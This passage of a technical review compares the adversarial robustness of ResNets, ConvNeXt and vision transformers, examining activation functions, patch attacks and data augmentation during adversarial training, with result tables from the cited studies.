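Catastrophic overfitting can also produce a low score under PGD-5. It occurs when a network trained on one-step examples learns to resist that one step but remains vulnerable to attacks with several steps. Croce and Hein (2022) encountered it with a ConvNeXt and a modified ResNet-50 in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, and prevented it by adding attack steps during training. The success of the gradual schedule supports Bai and colleagues' explanation, but a low PGD-5 score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two failures.

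They also swapped the training recipes. In the table, "CNN recipe" means SGD with stepped learning rates and no heavy augmentation. All attacks have a budget of 4/255.

| Network and activation | Recipe for adversarial training | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ReLU | CNN recipe | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50, GELU | CNN recipe | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
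| DeiT-S, GELU | AdamW, heavy augmentation with gradual increase | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |
| DeiT-S, GELU | CNN recipe | 59.9% | 31.9% | – |
| ResNet-50 | CNN recipe with AdamW | collapsed | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | CNN recipe with heavy augmentation | unstable, sometimes collapsed | – | – |

With its usual ReLU activation, ResNet-50 trailed DeiT-S by 9 points under AutoAttack. Replacing ReLU with GELU, which DeiT-S already used, brought the two within a hundredth of a point of each other. A match that close is luck, since two runs of the same network would normally differ by more. But Croce and Hein also found rough parity when they retested the two published models on 1,000 images, measuring robust accuracy of 36.7% for the ResNet-50 and 35.6% for DeiT-S.

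The paper's abstract describes this result misleadingly when it says that CNNs can be as robust as transformers "if they properly adopt Transformers' training recipes". In adversarial training against pixel perturbations, the two parts of the recipe that Bai and colleagues transferred, AdamW and heavy augmentation, made the CNN's training collapse or become unstable. The improvement came from the activation function, which is part of the architecture. The abstract's wording does fit the patch-attack experiments, where augmentation was the deciding factor.

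Later readers have accepted the abstract's account. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) states that Bai and colleagues used the same optimiser and augmentation schedule for CNNs and transformers, and that CNNs matched transformers under PGD and AutoAttack once they were trained with strong augmentation and AdamW. But the table shows that the two equally robust networks were trained with different optimisers and different augmentation.

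The two networks also match only when each is trained with the recipe that suits it. When both use the CNN recipe, the GELU version of ResNet-50 beats DeiT-S by 8 points under PGD-100 and by more than 7 on clean images. Wightman and colleagues found the same difficulty for clean accuracy, but with smaller differences. Bai and colleagues attribute the transformer's poor result to overfitting without heavy augmentation and to SGD, which works poorly with the very uneven gradients in attention layers. They changed the augmentation and the optimizer together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

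ResNet-50 does not always collapse under AdamW either. Croce and Hein trained a GELU version adversarially with AdamW for 100 epochs and got 36.7%, the same as they measured for Bai and colleagues' SGD version. They started from ordinarily trained weights, used two attack steps and left out heavy augmentation. Any of these choices might have kept training stable, and later, similar recipes have reached well over 36%.

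### Why a smooth activation helps

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while GELU's slope changes gradually. Ordinary training uses gradients only to update the weights, but adversarial training also uses them to construct the attack, so poor gradients harm both steps.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, separated the two effects. They trained a ResNet-50 that always computed its output with ReLU, but for some gradient calculations they replaced ReLU's slope with that of a smooth approximation:

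$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\big(1+e^{\alpha x}\big), \qquad f'(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}, \qquad \alpha = 10$$

When a unit's input is −0.01, ReLU's slope is 0, so to the attacker changing the input appears to have no effect, although a tiny increase would switch the unit on. The smooth function's slope there is about 0.48. At +0.01, ReLU's slope has jumped to 1, while the smooth function's is about 0.52. The smooth slope is a better guide to how the output will change over a step of realistic size.

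| Where the smooth slope replaces ReLU's | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-200 at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| constructing the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Better gradients for the attack make the training examples harder, which lowers clean accuracy slightly. Better gradients for the weight updates improve both clean and robust accuracy, and they add more robustness than better attack gradients do. Using the smooth function in the forward pass as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%, and SiLU, a close relative of GELU, reached 42.3%.

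More computation during training did not make up for the harm from ReLU's gradients. Adding a second attack step raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. Doubling the number of epochs raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8.

The evidence suggests that gradient masking does not explain the higher scores seen after a change to the gradients. Xie and colleagues found that smooth slopes make one-step attacks stronger, cutting the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 from 16.9% to 12.9%. In Bai and colleagues' results, GELU's advantage over ReLU grew from 8.0 points under PGD-100 to 9.1 under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. If GELU only hid adversarial examples from PGD, its advantage should have shrunk under AutoAttack.

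The size of the benefit is less certain. In a 16-epoch experiment by Croce and Hein, switching a standard ResNet-50 from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy only from 28.1% to 29.6%, a difference that could be chance on 1,000 images. When the ResNet-50 already had a patch stem, the same switch raised it from 27.4% to 33.4%. The benefit of GELU therefore seems to depend on the rest of the network and on the training, and it will not always be nine points.

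### The Texture Patch Attack

A patch attack has a different threat model. The attacker may change only a small region of the image but can change it completely, so the patch is usually visible. Bai and colleagues used the Texture Patch Attack from *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020). It is designed for attackers who can see a network's output scores but not its gradients.

The attack needs a stock of textures. For each ImageNet class, Yang and colleagues passed training photographs through VGG19, an older CNN, and recorded which of its features tend to appear together, regardless of where. Such a record captures texture and discards shape. They grouped the records into 30 clusters per class and generated one texture image from each, 30,000 in all. The attack on a single photograph then runs as follows:

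1. An agent, a small network that learns by trial and error, picks a position on the photograph, a texture, and the piece of the texture to cut out.
2. It pastes the piece onto the photograph and submits the result to the target network.
3. Its reward is ln(1 − y), where y is the target's score for the correct class, so it learns to make choices that lower y.
4. If the target still answers correctly at the end of the search, a new agent adds another patch, up to a fixed limit.

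In attacks on the ordinarily trained networks, Bai and colleagues allowed four patches covering at most 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. They suspected that data augmentation had caused this 28-point gap, so they retrained ResNet-50 with every combination of the three augmentation methods used to train DeiT-S.

| Network | RandAugment | Mixup | CutMix | Clean accuracy | Texture Patch Attack |
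|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | no | no | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 | yes | no | no | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 | no | yes | no | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 | no | no | yes | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50 | yes | yes | no | 75.7% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-50 | yes | no | yes | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50 | no | yes | yes | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| ResNet-50 | yes | yes | yes | 76.4% | 48.6% |
| DeiT-S | yes | yes | yes | 76.8% | 47.7% |

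This is the clearest case in the dispute of augmentation closing a gap between the two families. CutMix alone takes ResNet-50 past DeiT-S, and adding RandAugment takes it further. The fairest comparison uses all three methods, and there the networks are within a percentage point of each other. ResNet-50 kept its ReLU activation and its clean accuracy hardly changed, so neither the activation nor clean accuracy can explain the improvement. With ten patches instead of four, the best ResNet-50 kept 34.5% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 28.9%.

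CutMix resembles the patch attack, since both paste foreign rectangles into a photograph, and it trains the network to stay fairly confident in the original class when the rectangle is small. Mixup, which changes every pixel slightly, helps much less, and adding it to CutMix lowers the benefit of CutMix from 29.4 points to 20.1, possibly because training alternates between the two and the network sees fewer pasted rectangles.

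Bai and colleagues did not run this attack on a DeiT-S trained without CutMix, so it is unknown whether the transformer needs CutMix as much as the CNN does. Their version of the attack was also fairly weak. In Yang and colleagues' own experiments, eight patches of 2% each reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3%, covering 3.1% of the image on average. A network that keeps half its accuracy against a limited search over ready-made textures could still fail against a patch designed using the network's gradients.

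### Patches built from gradients

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tested such patches on DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 trained with exactly the same settings. On clean images, ResNet-50 reached 78.8% accuracy and DeiT-S 79.9%. They replaced one or more 16 × 16 pixel squares, each about 0.5% of the image, with noise, and optimized the noise over 10,000 gradient steps to make the network misclassify the image. The squares coincided with the patches into which DeiT-S divides its input.

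The fooling rate is the share of images that a network misclassifies after the change, out of those that both networks classified correctly before it. For comparison, Gu, Tresp and Qin also applied natural corruptions such as noise and blur to randomly chosen squares.

| Change to the image | ResNet-50 fooled | DeiT-S fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 adversarial patch | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 adversarial patches | 59.3% | 95.4% |
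| 4 adversarial patches | 87.2% | 100% |
| 32 naturally corrupted patches | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 naturally corrupted patches | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| all 196 patches naturally corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% |

DeiT-S is more robust than ResNet-50 to natural corruption but much less robust to adversarial attack. Both models were trained with the same recipe, which rules out augmentation as the reason. The result is consistent with Bai and colleagues' table, because both papers show that a well-augmented ResNet-50 is at least as hard to fool with patches as DeiT-S. It also shows that CutMix protects far less against an attacker who can use the model's gradients, since a single patch covering 0.5% of the image fooled the augmented ResNet-50 almost a third of the time.

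Gu and colleagues trace the transformer's weakness to attention. In a self-attention layer, the weight that patch i gives to patch j is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(Z_{ik}/T)}$$

where Z_ij measures how well patch j matches what patch i is looking for, and T is normally 1. The exponential lets one patch take over. DeiT-S has 197 inputs to each layer (196 patches and one extra token), and if one patch scores 8 points above all the others, it receives about 94% of the weight. A convolution has no comparable mechanism, since its weights do not depend on the image.

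Several of their results support this account. Raising T makes the weights more even (with T = 2, the patch in the example would receive about 22%) and made DeiT more robust to patches with little loss of clean accuracy. MLP-Mixer, which cuts images into patches but has no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, about the same as ResNet-50. Swin was about as robust as the CNNs, which also fits the account because a patch in Swin can attract attention only within its own window. When the attacker's square straddled several of the transformer's patches, DeiT-S's fooling rate fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still above the CNN's.

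Normalisation matters as well as attention. On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues added group normalisation to a ResNet-18 that already used weight standardisation, and its fooling rate rose from 51.3% to 71.1%. Both techniques are part of BiT, the enlarged ResNet that several studies compare with ViTs, so such a comparison would not separate the effect of attention from that of normalisation.

Ordinary gradient attacks may understate the transformer's weakness. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) split the gradient of an attention layer into two parts, one passing through the attention weights and the other through the patch contents. The part through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller, so PGD behaves almost as if the weights were fixed and does little to redirect attention. They therefore attacked the attention scores Z directly, pushing every patch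 to attend to the adversarial one. With this attack, patches covering 0.5% of the image reduced the accuracy of some ViTs to 0%.

### How the ranking changes with the attacker's freedom

In Gu and colleagues' main test, the attacker was given the patch's position. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker choose the position as well. The attack picks the patch that receives the most attention from the others in a transformer's fifth layer, or the patch with the largest gradients in a CNN. In tests of the official DeiT and ResNet models on 2,500 images, one unrestricted patch reduced accuracy to 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50.

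They describe the DeiTs as consistently less robust than ResNets of similar size, but the largest pair are nearly equal, at 22.1% for DeiT-B and 22.6% for ResNet-152. Adding a loss term that draws attention to the patch lowered DeiT-B to 19.0%.

Fu and colleagues also limited how far each value inside the patch could move, and the order reversed:

| Limit on changes within one patch | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
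|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| 32/255 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| none | 6.3% | 24.0% |

Spreading the changes out had a similar effect. When the attacker could alter 0.5% of the image's pixels within a single patch, DeiT-S kept 7.9% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 24.0%. When the same share of pixels could be anywhere in the image, DeiT-S kept 3.6% and ResNet-50 kept 0.2%. Transformers looked better against faint or scattered changes but worse against strong, concentrated ones. This agrees with the results for tiny perturbations of whole images, where plain ViTs tend to be more robust.

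The transformer's lead against faint patches may come partly from training, because the official ResNet-50 was not trained with the DeiT recipe. Gu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained with that recipe and also tested a patch limited to about 8/255. It fooled their ResNet-50 2.9% of the time and DeiT-S 4.1% of the time, so the transformer had no lead. The two attacks chose patch positions differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

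Croce and Hein gave the attacker still more freedom. For each image, they tried a 16 × 16 patch in all 196 positions that line up with the transformer's grid and in 169 positions centred on the grid's corners. They ran 20 steps of APGD at each position, then 480 more at the most promising fifth. The table gives the accuracy on 1,000 images, each attacked with the most effective patch found for it. XCiT-S is the hybrid that computes attention between channels.

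| Training | DeiT-S | XCiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.0% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| adversarial (ℓ∞, 4/255) | 21.4% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

For ordinarily trained networks, the 18-point difference between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 in Fu and colleagues' test shrinks to about one point. Most of the difference therefore reflected how hard it was to find successful attacks on each network, much as the Boundary Attack had exaggerated the lead of ViTs over CNNs. The best of the three is a transformer, though its channel attention works differently from the attention that Gu and colleagues and Lovisotto and colleagues studied. Croce and Hein also repeated one of Lovisotto and colleagues' tests, in which a patch in a fixed corner had left DeiT-B with 13.1% accuracy. They reduced its accuracy to 0% using APGD and a loss that compares class scores, without targeting attention, so a good general-purpose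 attack can evidently find these patches too.

The second row covers the two networks that Bai and colleagues had found equally robust to pixel perturbations, plus XCiT-S. Adversarial training with faint changes to the whole image gave every network some protection against strong changes to a small area, and DeiT-S gained the most. Its 7-point lead over ResNet-50 is probably more than sampling error. DeiT-S is also far ahead of ResNet-50 under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. But a ConvNeXt-T that Croce and Hein trained adversarially kept 21.9% accuracy against patches, so attention isn't necessary for that level of robustness.

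Recent work on patches rarely controls for training. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combines adversarial patches with random noise and reports that ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 1.6–3.4%, while ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny kept most of the accuracy they had under patches alone. It attributes this difference to global attention. But ViT-B/16 has about seven times as many parameters as ResNet-18, the kind of imbalance Bai and colleagues objected to in 2021, and Swin-Tiny's attention is local. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) tested ViTs using techniques designed to make realistic patches for CNNs and found that the patches carried over. How well a ViT resisted them depended strongly on the amount of pre-training data and the pre-training method.

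### Patch Mixing on ConvNeXt and Swin

CutMix made ResNet-50 as robust as DeiT-S to pasted textures. In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) pasted squares from other photographs into test images and compared two newer networks, ConvNeXt and Swin. ConvNeXt lost accuracy much faster than Swin as the number of squares grew. Both networks normally train with Mixup and CutMix, so a lack of CutMix can't explain this gap.

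In Patch Mixing, Lee, Bargal and colleagues divide the image into a 7 × 7 grid and replace randomly chosen cells with the matching cells of another image. Like CutMix, the method mixes the labels in proportion to area, though with some label smoothing. The main difference is that it scatters the replacements across the image instead of pasting in one rectangle. During training, each batch had an equal chance of Mixup, CutMix or Patch Mixing. They switched off Random Erasing because combining it with Patch Mixing removed too much of the image.

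ConvNeXt trained with this augmentation matched the original Swin on images with pasted squares, while the same training barely changed Swin's results. This fits the idea that Swin already ignores irrelevant patches and that a CNN can learn to do so from suitable data. This experiment is also the closest one here to a full comparison of architecture and augmentation, since it tests both networks with and without the augmentation.

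Patch Mixing closed the gap between ConvNeXt and Swin mainly on images like those it produces, and helped much less with other kinds of obstruction. One of Lee and colleagues' test sets covers 10% to 30% of each ImageNet photograph with cut-out objects such as drones or popcorn. On this set, Patch Mixing raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 47.6% to 48.9%, still far below the 56.5% of Swin-T without Patch Mixing, and Swin-T also gained 0.7 points. On photographs of household objects behind coloured blocks, ConvNeXt-T rose from 40.4% to 42.6% and Swin-T fell from 41.9% to 40.2%, but ConvNeXt-S did not change and Swin-S gained 3.9 points.

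The squares pasted in these tests came from ordinary photographs and were not optimised to cause errors. Optimisation matters because Gu and colleagues found DeiT-S more robust than ResNet-50 to naturally corrupted patches but less robust to adversarial ones. It is still unknown whether Patch Mixing would help ConvNeXt against a patch built from the network's own gradients.

### Natural changes

Bai and colleagues attribute DeiT-S's advantage on images that no attacker has altered to its architecture. DeiT-S had a mean corruption error of 48.0 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, against 57.9 for the standard ResNet-50 and 52.3 for the best of the ResNet-50 recipes they tried. In a follow-up, *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) traced the advantage to parts of the architecture other than attention. Using the 300-epoch DeiT recipe throughout, they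 gave a ResNet a patch stem, larger filters and fewer activation and normalisation layers. The modified ResNet had a mean corruption error of 42.3, against 42.8 for DeiT-S, and beat DeiT-S by 2.4 to 4.0 points on three sets of stylised pictures, sketches and other renditions.

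## Augmentation during adversarial training

Bai and colleagues kept heavy augmentation because transformers normally need it, although they had to introduce it gradually before their DeiT-S would train on adversarial examples. Adversarial training may change that need. Augmentation could supply variety that the network lacks, or it could make the task too difficult, since the attack already makes every training image harder. There is evidence for both. On CIFAR-10, CutMix made adversarially trained CNNs more robust, but on ImageNet, transformers did better without CutMix and the other heavy methods.

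### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, a network's robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then falls, while its robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and clean accuracy does not reveal it. In *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023), the robust accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack fell from 48.2% at the best epoch to 42.5% at the last, while clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 84.0%.

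The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Augmentation is worth using only if it beats this. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) recounts that three earlier studies tried to do so and failed. Methods such as Mixup and Cutout slowed the late decline in robust accuracy but did not raise its peak, so plain random crops with early stopping did just as well.

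Extra data was more effective. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 outside images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, the decline disappeared. This suggests that the network overfits because it sees too few different images, a problem that augmentation might reduce.

### CutMix with weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues made augmentation work by combining it with weight averaging. A second set of weights θ′ follows the trained weights θ, with an update after every training step:

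$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The averaged weights θ′ replace θ at test time. With τ = 0.999, they mostly reflect the last 1,000 steps, or about ten epochs at this study's batch size.

In their main experiments, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 400 epochs on ten-step attacks with a budget of 8/255. They augmented each image before attacking it, because pasting in a patch afterwards would erase part of the perturbation. They measured robust accuracy with a set of attacks that gave almost the same results as AutoAttack, and used early stopping throughout.

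| Augmentation | Robust accuracy without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Random crops | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.5% |

The 52.5% is calculated from another of their results, in which combining the predictions of two CutMix networks gave 56.35%, 3.82 points better than one network alone. Without averaging, CutMix does no better than crops, in line with the earlier studies, but with averaging it leads by three points. That lead is well beyond chance, since ten runs of each kind in an earlier version of the paper, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), gave 54.44 ± 0.39% for crops and 57.50 ± 0.24% for CutMix.

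They explain this by comparing averaging to a committee, which benefits from members that are equally good but make different mistakes. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level late in training. Three snapshots from one run had about the same robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. With crops alone, later snapshots are worse than earlier ones, so a long average includes too many poor snapshots. The best τ for crops was 0.9925, which covers only about 133 steps, whereas CutMix kept improving as the average grew longer.

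The first row of the table does not fit this explanation well. A network trained without augmentation should overfit the most and so benefit the least from averaging, yet averaging improved it by 7.5 points, more than it improved either of the other networks. The committee effect may well be real, but averaging must also help in some other way.

### Network size and extra data

The largest network, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, achieved the best result, 60.07%. All the networks in the next table used weight averaging, and the last two also trained on the 500,000 extra images.

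| Network | Robust accuracy, crops | Robust accuracy, CutMix | Change in robust accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 52.3% | +1.8 | −2.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 52.5% | 54.8% | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 54.4% | 57.5% | +3.1 | +1.8 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 55.7% | 59.3% | +3.6 | +2.0 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.2% | 60.1% | +2.9 | +1.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10, extra data | 63.1% | 62.1% | −1.0 | +0.5 |
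| WideResNet-70-16, extra data | 65.9% | 66.6% | +0.7 | +1.7 |

CutMix improves the robustness of every network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but the two smallest lose clean accuracy, which suggests that they struggle to fit the mixed images. With extra data, the large network gains slightly from CutMix and the smaller one loses one point. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that real images are more useful than altered ones, and that the smaller network lacks the capacity to learn from both. However, the loss is only about twice the variation expected between runs, and it did not appear in the ℓ2 threat model, where CutMix raised the same network from 80.1% to 81.0% with extra data.

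Other methods helped less. Mixup added about one point, and only when most blends stayed close to one of the original photographs. CutMix worked best with patches 20 pixels wide, which cover a large part of a 32 × 32 image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that Mixup destroys fine detail throughout the image, while CutMix leaves the detail inside each piece intact.

Their tests of single RandAugment operations suggest the same thing. Inverting the colours lowered robust accuracy by 5 to 7 points relative to the median operation, and reducing the number of colour levels lowered it by up to 4. RandAugment with averaging reached 55.5%, which rose to 56.5% after they removed these two operations and a third. Combining this reduced version with CutMix gave 58.1%. In the earlier version of the paper, RandAugment had done worse than crops. The later experiments used a different implementation and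 searched for a suitable strength, so RandAugment can help or harm the same network depending on its settings.

### Hardness and variety

Li and Spratling tried to find out which properties of an augmentation matter. They defined its hardness as

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{R(M, D)}{R(M, D')}$$

where R is the robust accuracy of a reference network M, D is the ordinary test set and D′ is the same set after augmentation. If the reference network keeps 48% on ordinary images and 40% on augmented ones, the hardness is 1.2.

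They trained networks on single transformations, such as rotation or a change of contrast, at up to seven levels of hardness. Harder transformations generally reduced robust overfitting. As hardness increased, robust accuracy rose at first while clean accuracy usually fell, but past a certain level both fell. When they kept the hardness about the same and drew from a larger pool of transformations, clean and robust accuracy both improved. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) found much the same for images that record many wavelengths of light at each pixel. No single operation improved both accuracies, but robustness rose steadily as the RandAugment pool grew.

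How hard an augmentation a network can tolerate depends on its capacity. The table compares PreActResNet-18 with WideResNet-34-1, a much smaller network that has no extra width despite its name. Each entry gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and last epochs, averaged over three runs without weight averaging.

| Augmentation | WideResNet-34-1, best / last | PreActResNet-18, best / last |
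|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 45.1% / 43.8% | 48.2% / 42.5% |
| CutMix | 45.1% / 44.5% | 49.7% / 48.1% |
| AutoAugment | 42.6% / 43.3% | 49.2% / 48.7% |
| Tuned mixture | 46.2% / 45.7% | 50.7% / 50.0% |

AutoAugment, which applies distortions chosen by an automatic search, lowers the small network's result by 2.5 points at its best epoch but raises the larger network's by about a point. The best Cutout square was 8 pixels wide on the small network and 20 on the larger. Li and Spratling's own method, the tuned mixture, combines flips, crops moved to a random position, changes of colour or shape, and Random Erasing, with strengths chosen for robustness. It was the only method they tried that left the small network more robust at the end of training than crops had made it at their best.

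These results also show that augmentation can help without weight averaging. CutMix alone raised PreActResNet-18's best robust accuracy by 1.5 points. Averaging added another 0.8 points with CutMix and 1.0 with crops, whereas in the experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues it helped CutMix more than crops. The two studies used different networks and training, and Li and Spratling tuned CutMix's strength for each network.

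### A lighter recipe for transformers

All of these experiments used CNNs and small images. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) tested augmentation on transformers and ImageNet. They started with XCiT-N12, which has only 3 million parameters, and 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They trained it adversarially with each of the sixteen combinations of Mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing, and kept flips, crops and colour jitter in every run. The table shows the seven most robust combinations and the combination of all four. The attack was APGD with cross-entropy loss, the first of AutoAttack's four attacks, at 4/255.

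| Heavy methods used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random Erasing | 67.3% | 39.2% |
| None | 66.8% | 39.2% |
| Mixup | 61.0% | 38.6% |
| Mixup, Random Erasing | 60.5% | 38.3% |
| Mixup, CutMix | 62.0% | 38.2% |
| RandAugment | 65.3% | 37.6% |
| RandAugment, Random Erasing | 64.8% | 37.6% |
| All four | 56.6% | 35.4% |

No combination of the four augmentations beat using none of them under attack. The hundred classes have 5,000 validation images, so the margin of error is over a point and the order of the top few is uncertain. The 3.8-point gap between using none and using all four is more reliable. Using all four also lowered clean accuracy by 10 points, which suggests that this very small network was too small for the task. CutMix alone did not make the top seven, although it was the best single method for the CNNs that Rebuffi and colleagues tested.

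Debenedetti and colleagues then moved to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and a larger network, XCiT-S12, with 26 million parameters. They started from the usual heavy training recipe for transformers and changed one thing at a time. The first change was an ε warm-up, which raises the attack's perturbation limit from zero to 4/255 over the first ten epochs. The last was a tenfold increase in weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

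| XCiT-S12, cumulative changes | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy recipe | 71.7% | 28.70% | – |
| ε warm-up | 72.0% | 29.36% | +0.66 |
| Basic augmentation only | 71.7% | 38.78% | +9.42 |
| Larger weight decay | 72.3% | 41.78% | +3.00 |

Removing heavy augmentation accounts for most of the 13-point improvement. Clean accuracy barely changed, so this network was not simply failing to learn the images, as the tiny XCiT-N12 was. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the changes were made. For example, Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that the larger weight decay helped because it replaced some of the regularisation that augmentation had provided. Adding Random Erasing to the final recipe lowered robust accuracy to 40.6%.

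This result changes the comparison between a transformer and a CNN. Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 with GELU had 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. XCiT-S12 scored 7 points lower than that with heavy augmentation and 6 points higher with the light recipe, so someone who tested only heavy augmentation, the usual recipe for transformers, would have concluded that the CNN was more robust.

### The same recipe on other networks

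The light recipe also helped three other networks, but the effect of augmentation is harder to isolate in these comparisons because Debenedetti and colleagues changed the weight decay and ε schedule at the same time. One of the three was PoolFormer, which is laid out like a transformer but mixes patches by averaging instead of attention. They left its weight decay unchanged because its training had collapsed with the larger value.

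| Network | AutoAttack, heavy recipe | AutoAttack, light recipe | Clean accuracy after ordinary training, heavy / light |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.7% | 41.8% | 80.5% / 79.0% |
| DeiT-S | 32.7% | 37.9% | 74.6% / 73.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | collapsed | 44.4% | 79.9% / 77.7% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.1% | 34.7% | 76.8% / 75.7% |

The heavy recipe gave all four networks higher clean accuracy in ordinary training, but the light recipe did as well or better for all four in adversarial training. ConvNeXt-T, a CNN, failed completely with the heavy recipe but reached the highest robust accuracy in the table with the light one, so the problem with heavy augmentation is not limited to networks that use attention. An ε warm-up alone did not prevent ConvNeXt-T's collapse, so the augmentation and the weight decay remain possible causes.

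PoolFormer's gain of 0.6 points is too small to distinguish from chance. Apart from the XCiT steps, this comparison comes closest to isolating augmentation, and it shows no sign of an effect as large as 9 points. Under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 3, however, PoolFormer gained 3.9 points from the light recipe, DeiT-S 5.1 and XCiT-S12 10.6.

With gradually increasing augmentation, Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S reached 35.5%, between the 32.7% and 37.9% that Debenedetti and colleagues got with the heavy and light recipes. Heavy augmentation from the start made DeiT-S collapse for Bai and colleagues but not for Debenedetti and colleagues, who think this is because they raised the learning rate more slowly, over ten epochs instead of five.

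### Weak attacks during training

Heavy augmentation might harm robustness by making the attacks used in training less effective. Adversarial training on ImageNet usually uses only one or two attack steps per image to save time. If those steps fail to find a harmful perturbation, the network trains on examples that are too easy and remains vulnerable to stronger attacks.

Debenedetti and colleagues measured this by comparing a k-step attack with a 200-step attack on the same images:

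$$d_k = \frac{L(x+\delta_k) - L(x+\delta_{200})}{L(x+\delta_{200})}$$

L is the network's loss and δ_k is the perturbation found by the k-step attack. If 200 steps raise the loss to 2.5 and one step raises it to 2.0, then d₁ is −0.2. A value near zero means that one step raises the loss almost as much as 200 steps do.

They computed this on all 50,000 validation images at points throughout training. One-step attacks stayed closest to full strength against XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt-T with the light recipe, and were weaker against ResNet-50. The attacks were extremely ineffective against XCiT-S12 with heavy augmentation, even with an ε warm-up. Across the networks, stronger attacks during training correlated with higher final robustness, though this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

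Another of their experiments supports a causal link. XCiT-L12 reached only 43.8% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained on one-step attacks, less than the smaller XCiT-M12, but it reached 47.6% when trained on two-step attacks. Extra steps might also have helped the networks trained with heavy augmentation, but Debenedetti and colleagues do not report testing this. Their results show that heavy augmentation works badly with very short attacks, but are weaker evidence that it is harmful in itself.

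### Transformers that start from trained weights

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, reached a more favourable conclusion about mixing. They took ViT-B and Swin-B networks pretrained non-adversarially on ImageNet and trained them adversarially for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 or Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), using ten-step attacks with a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, CutMix, Mixup and the two together all made ViT-B more robust to PGD-20, while RandAugment made it less robust. Swin-B behaved similarly on Imagenette.

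They show these results only as curves, but the size of the effect can be estimated from two sets of AutoAttack results that appear to differ only in whether training included CutMix and Mixup:

| Network and data | Robust accuracy, basic augmentation | Robust accuracy, with CutMix and Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 48.3% | 49.1% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 45.3% | 46.9% |
| ViT-B, Imagenette | 64.2% | 67.0% |
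| Swin-B, Imagenette | 74.0% | 74.6% |

All four gains are small. Imagenette's validation set has only 500 images, so ViT-B's 2.8-point gain there amounts to 14 images. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B's clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 83.2%.

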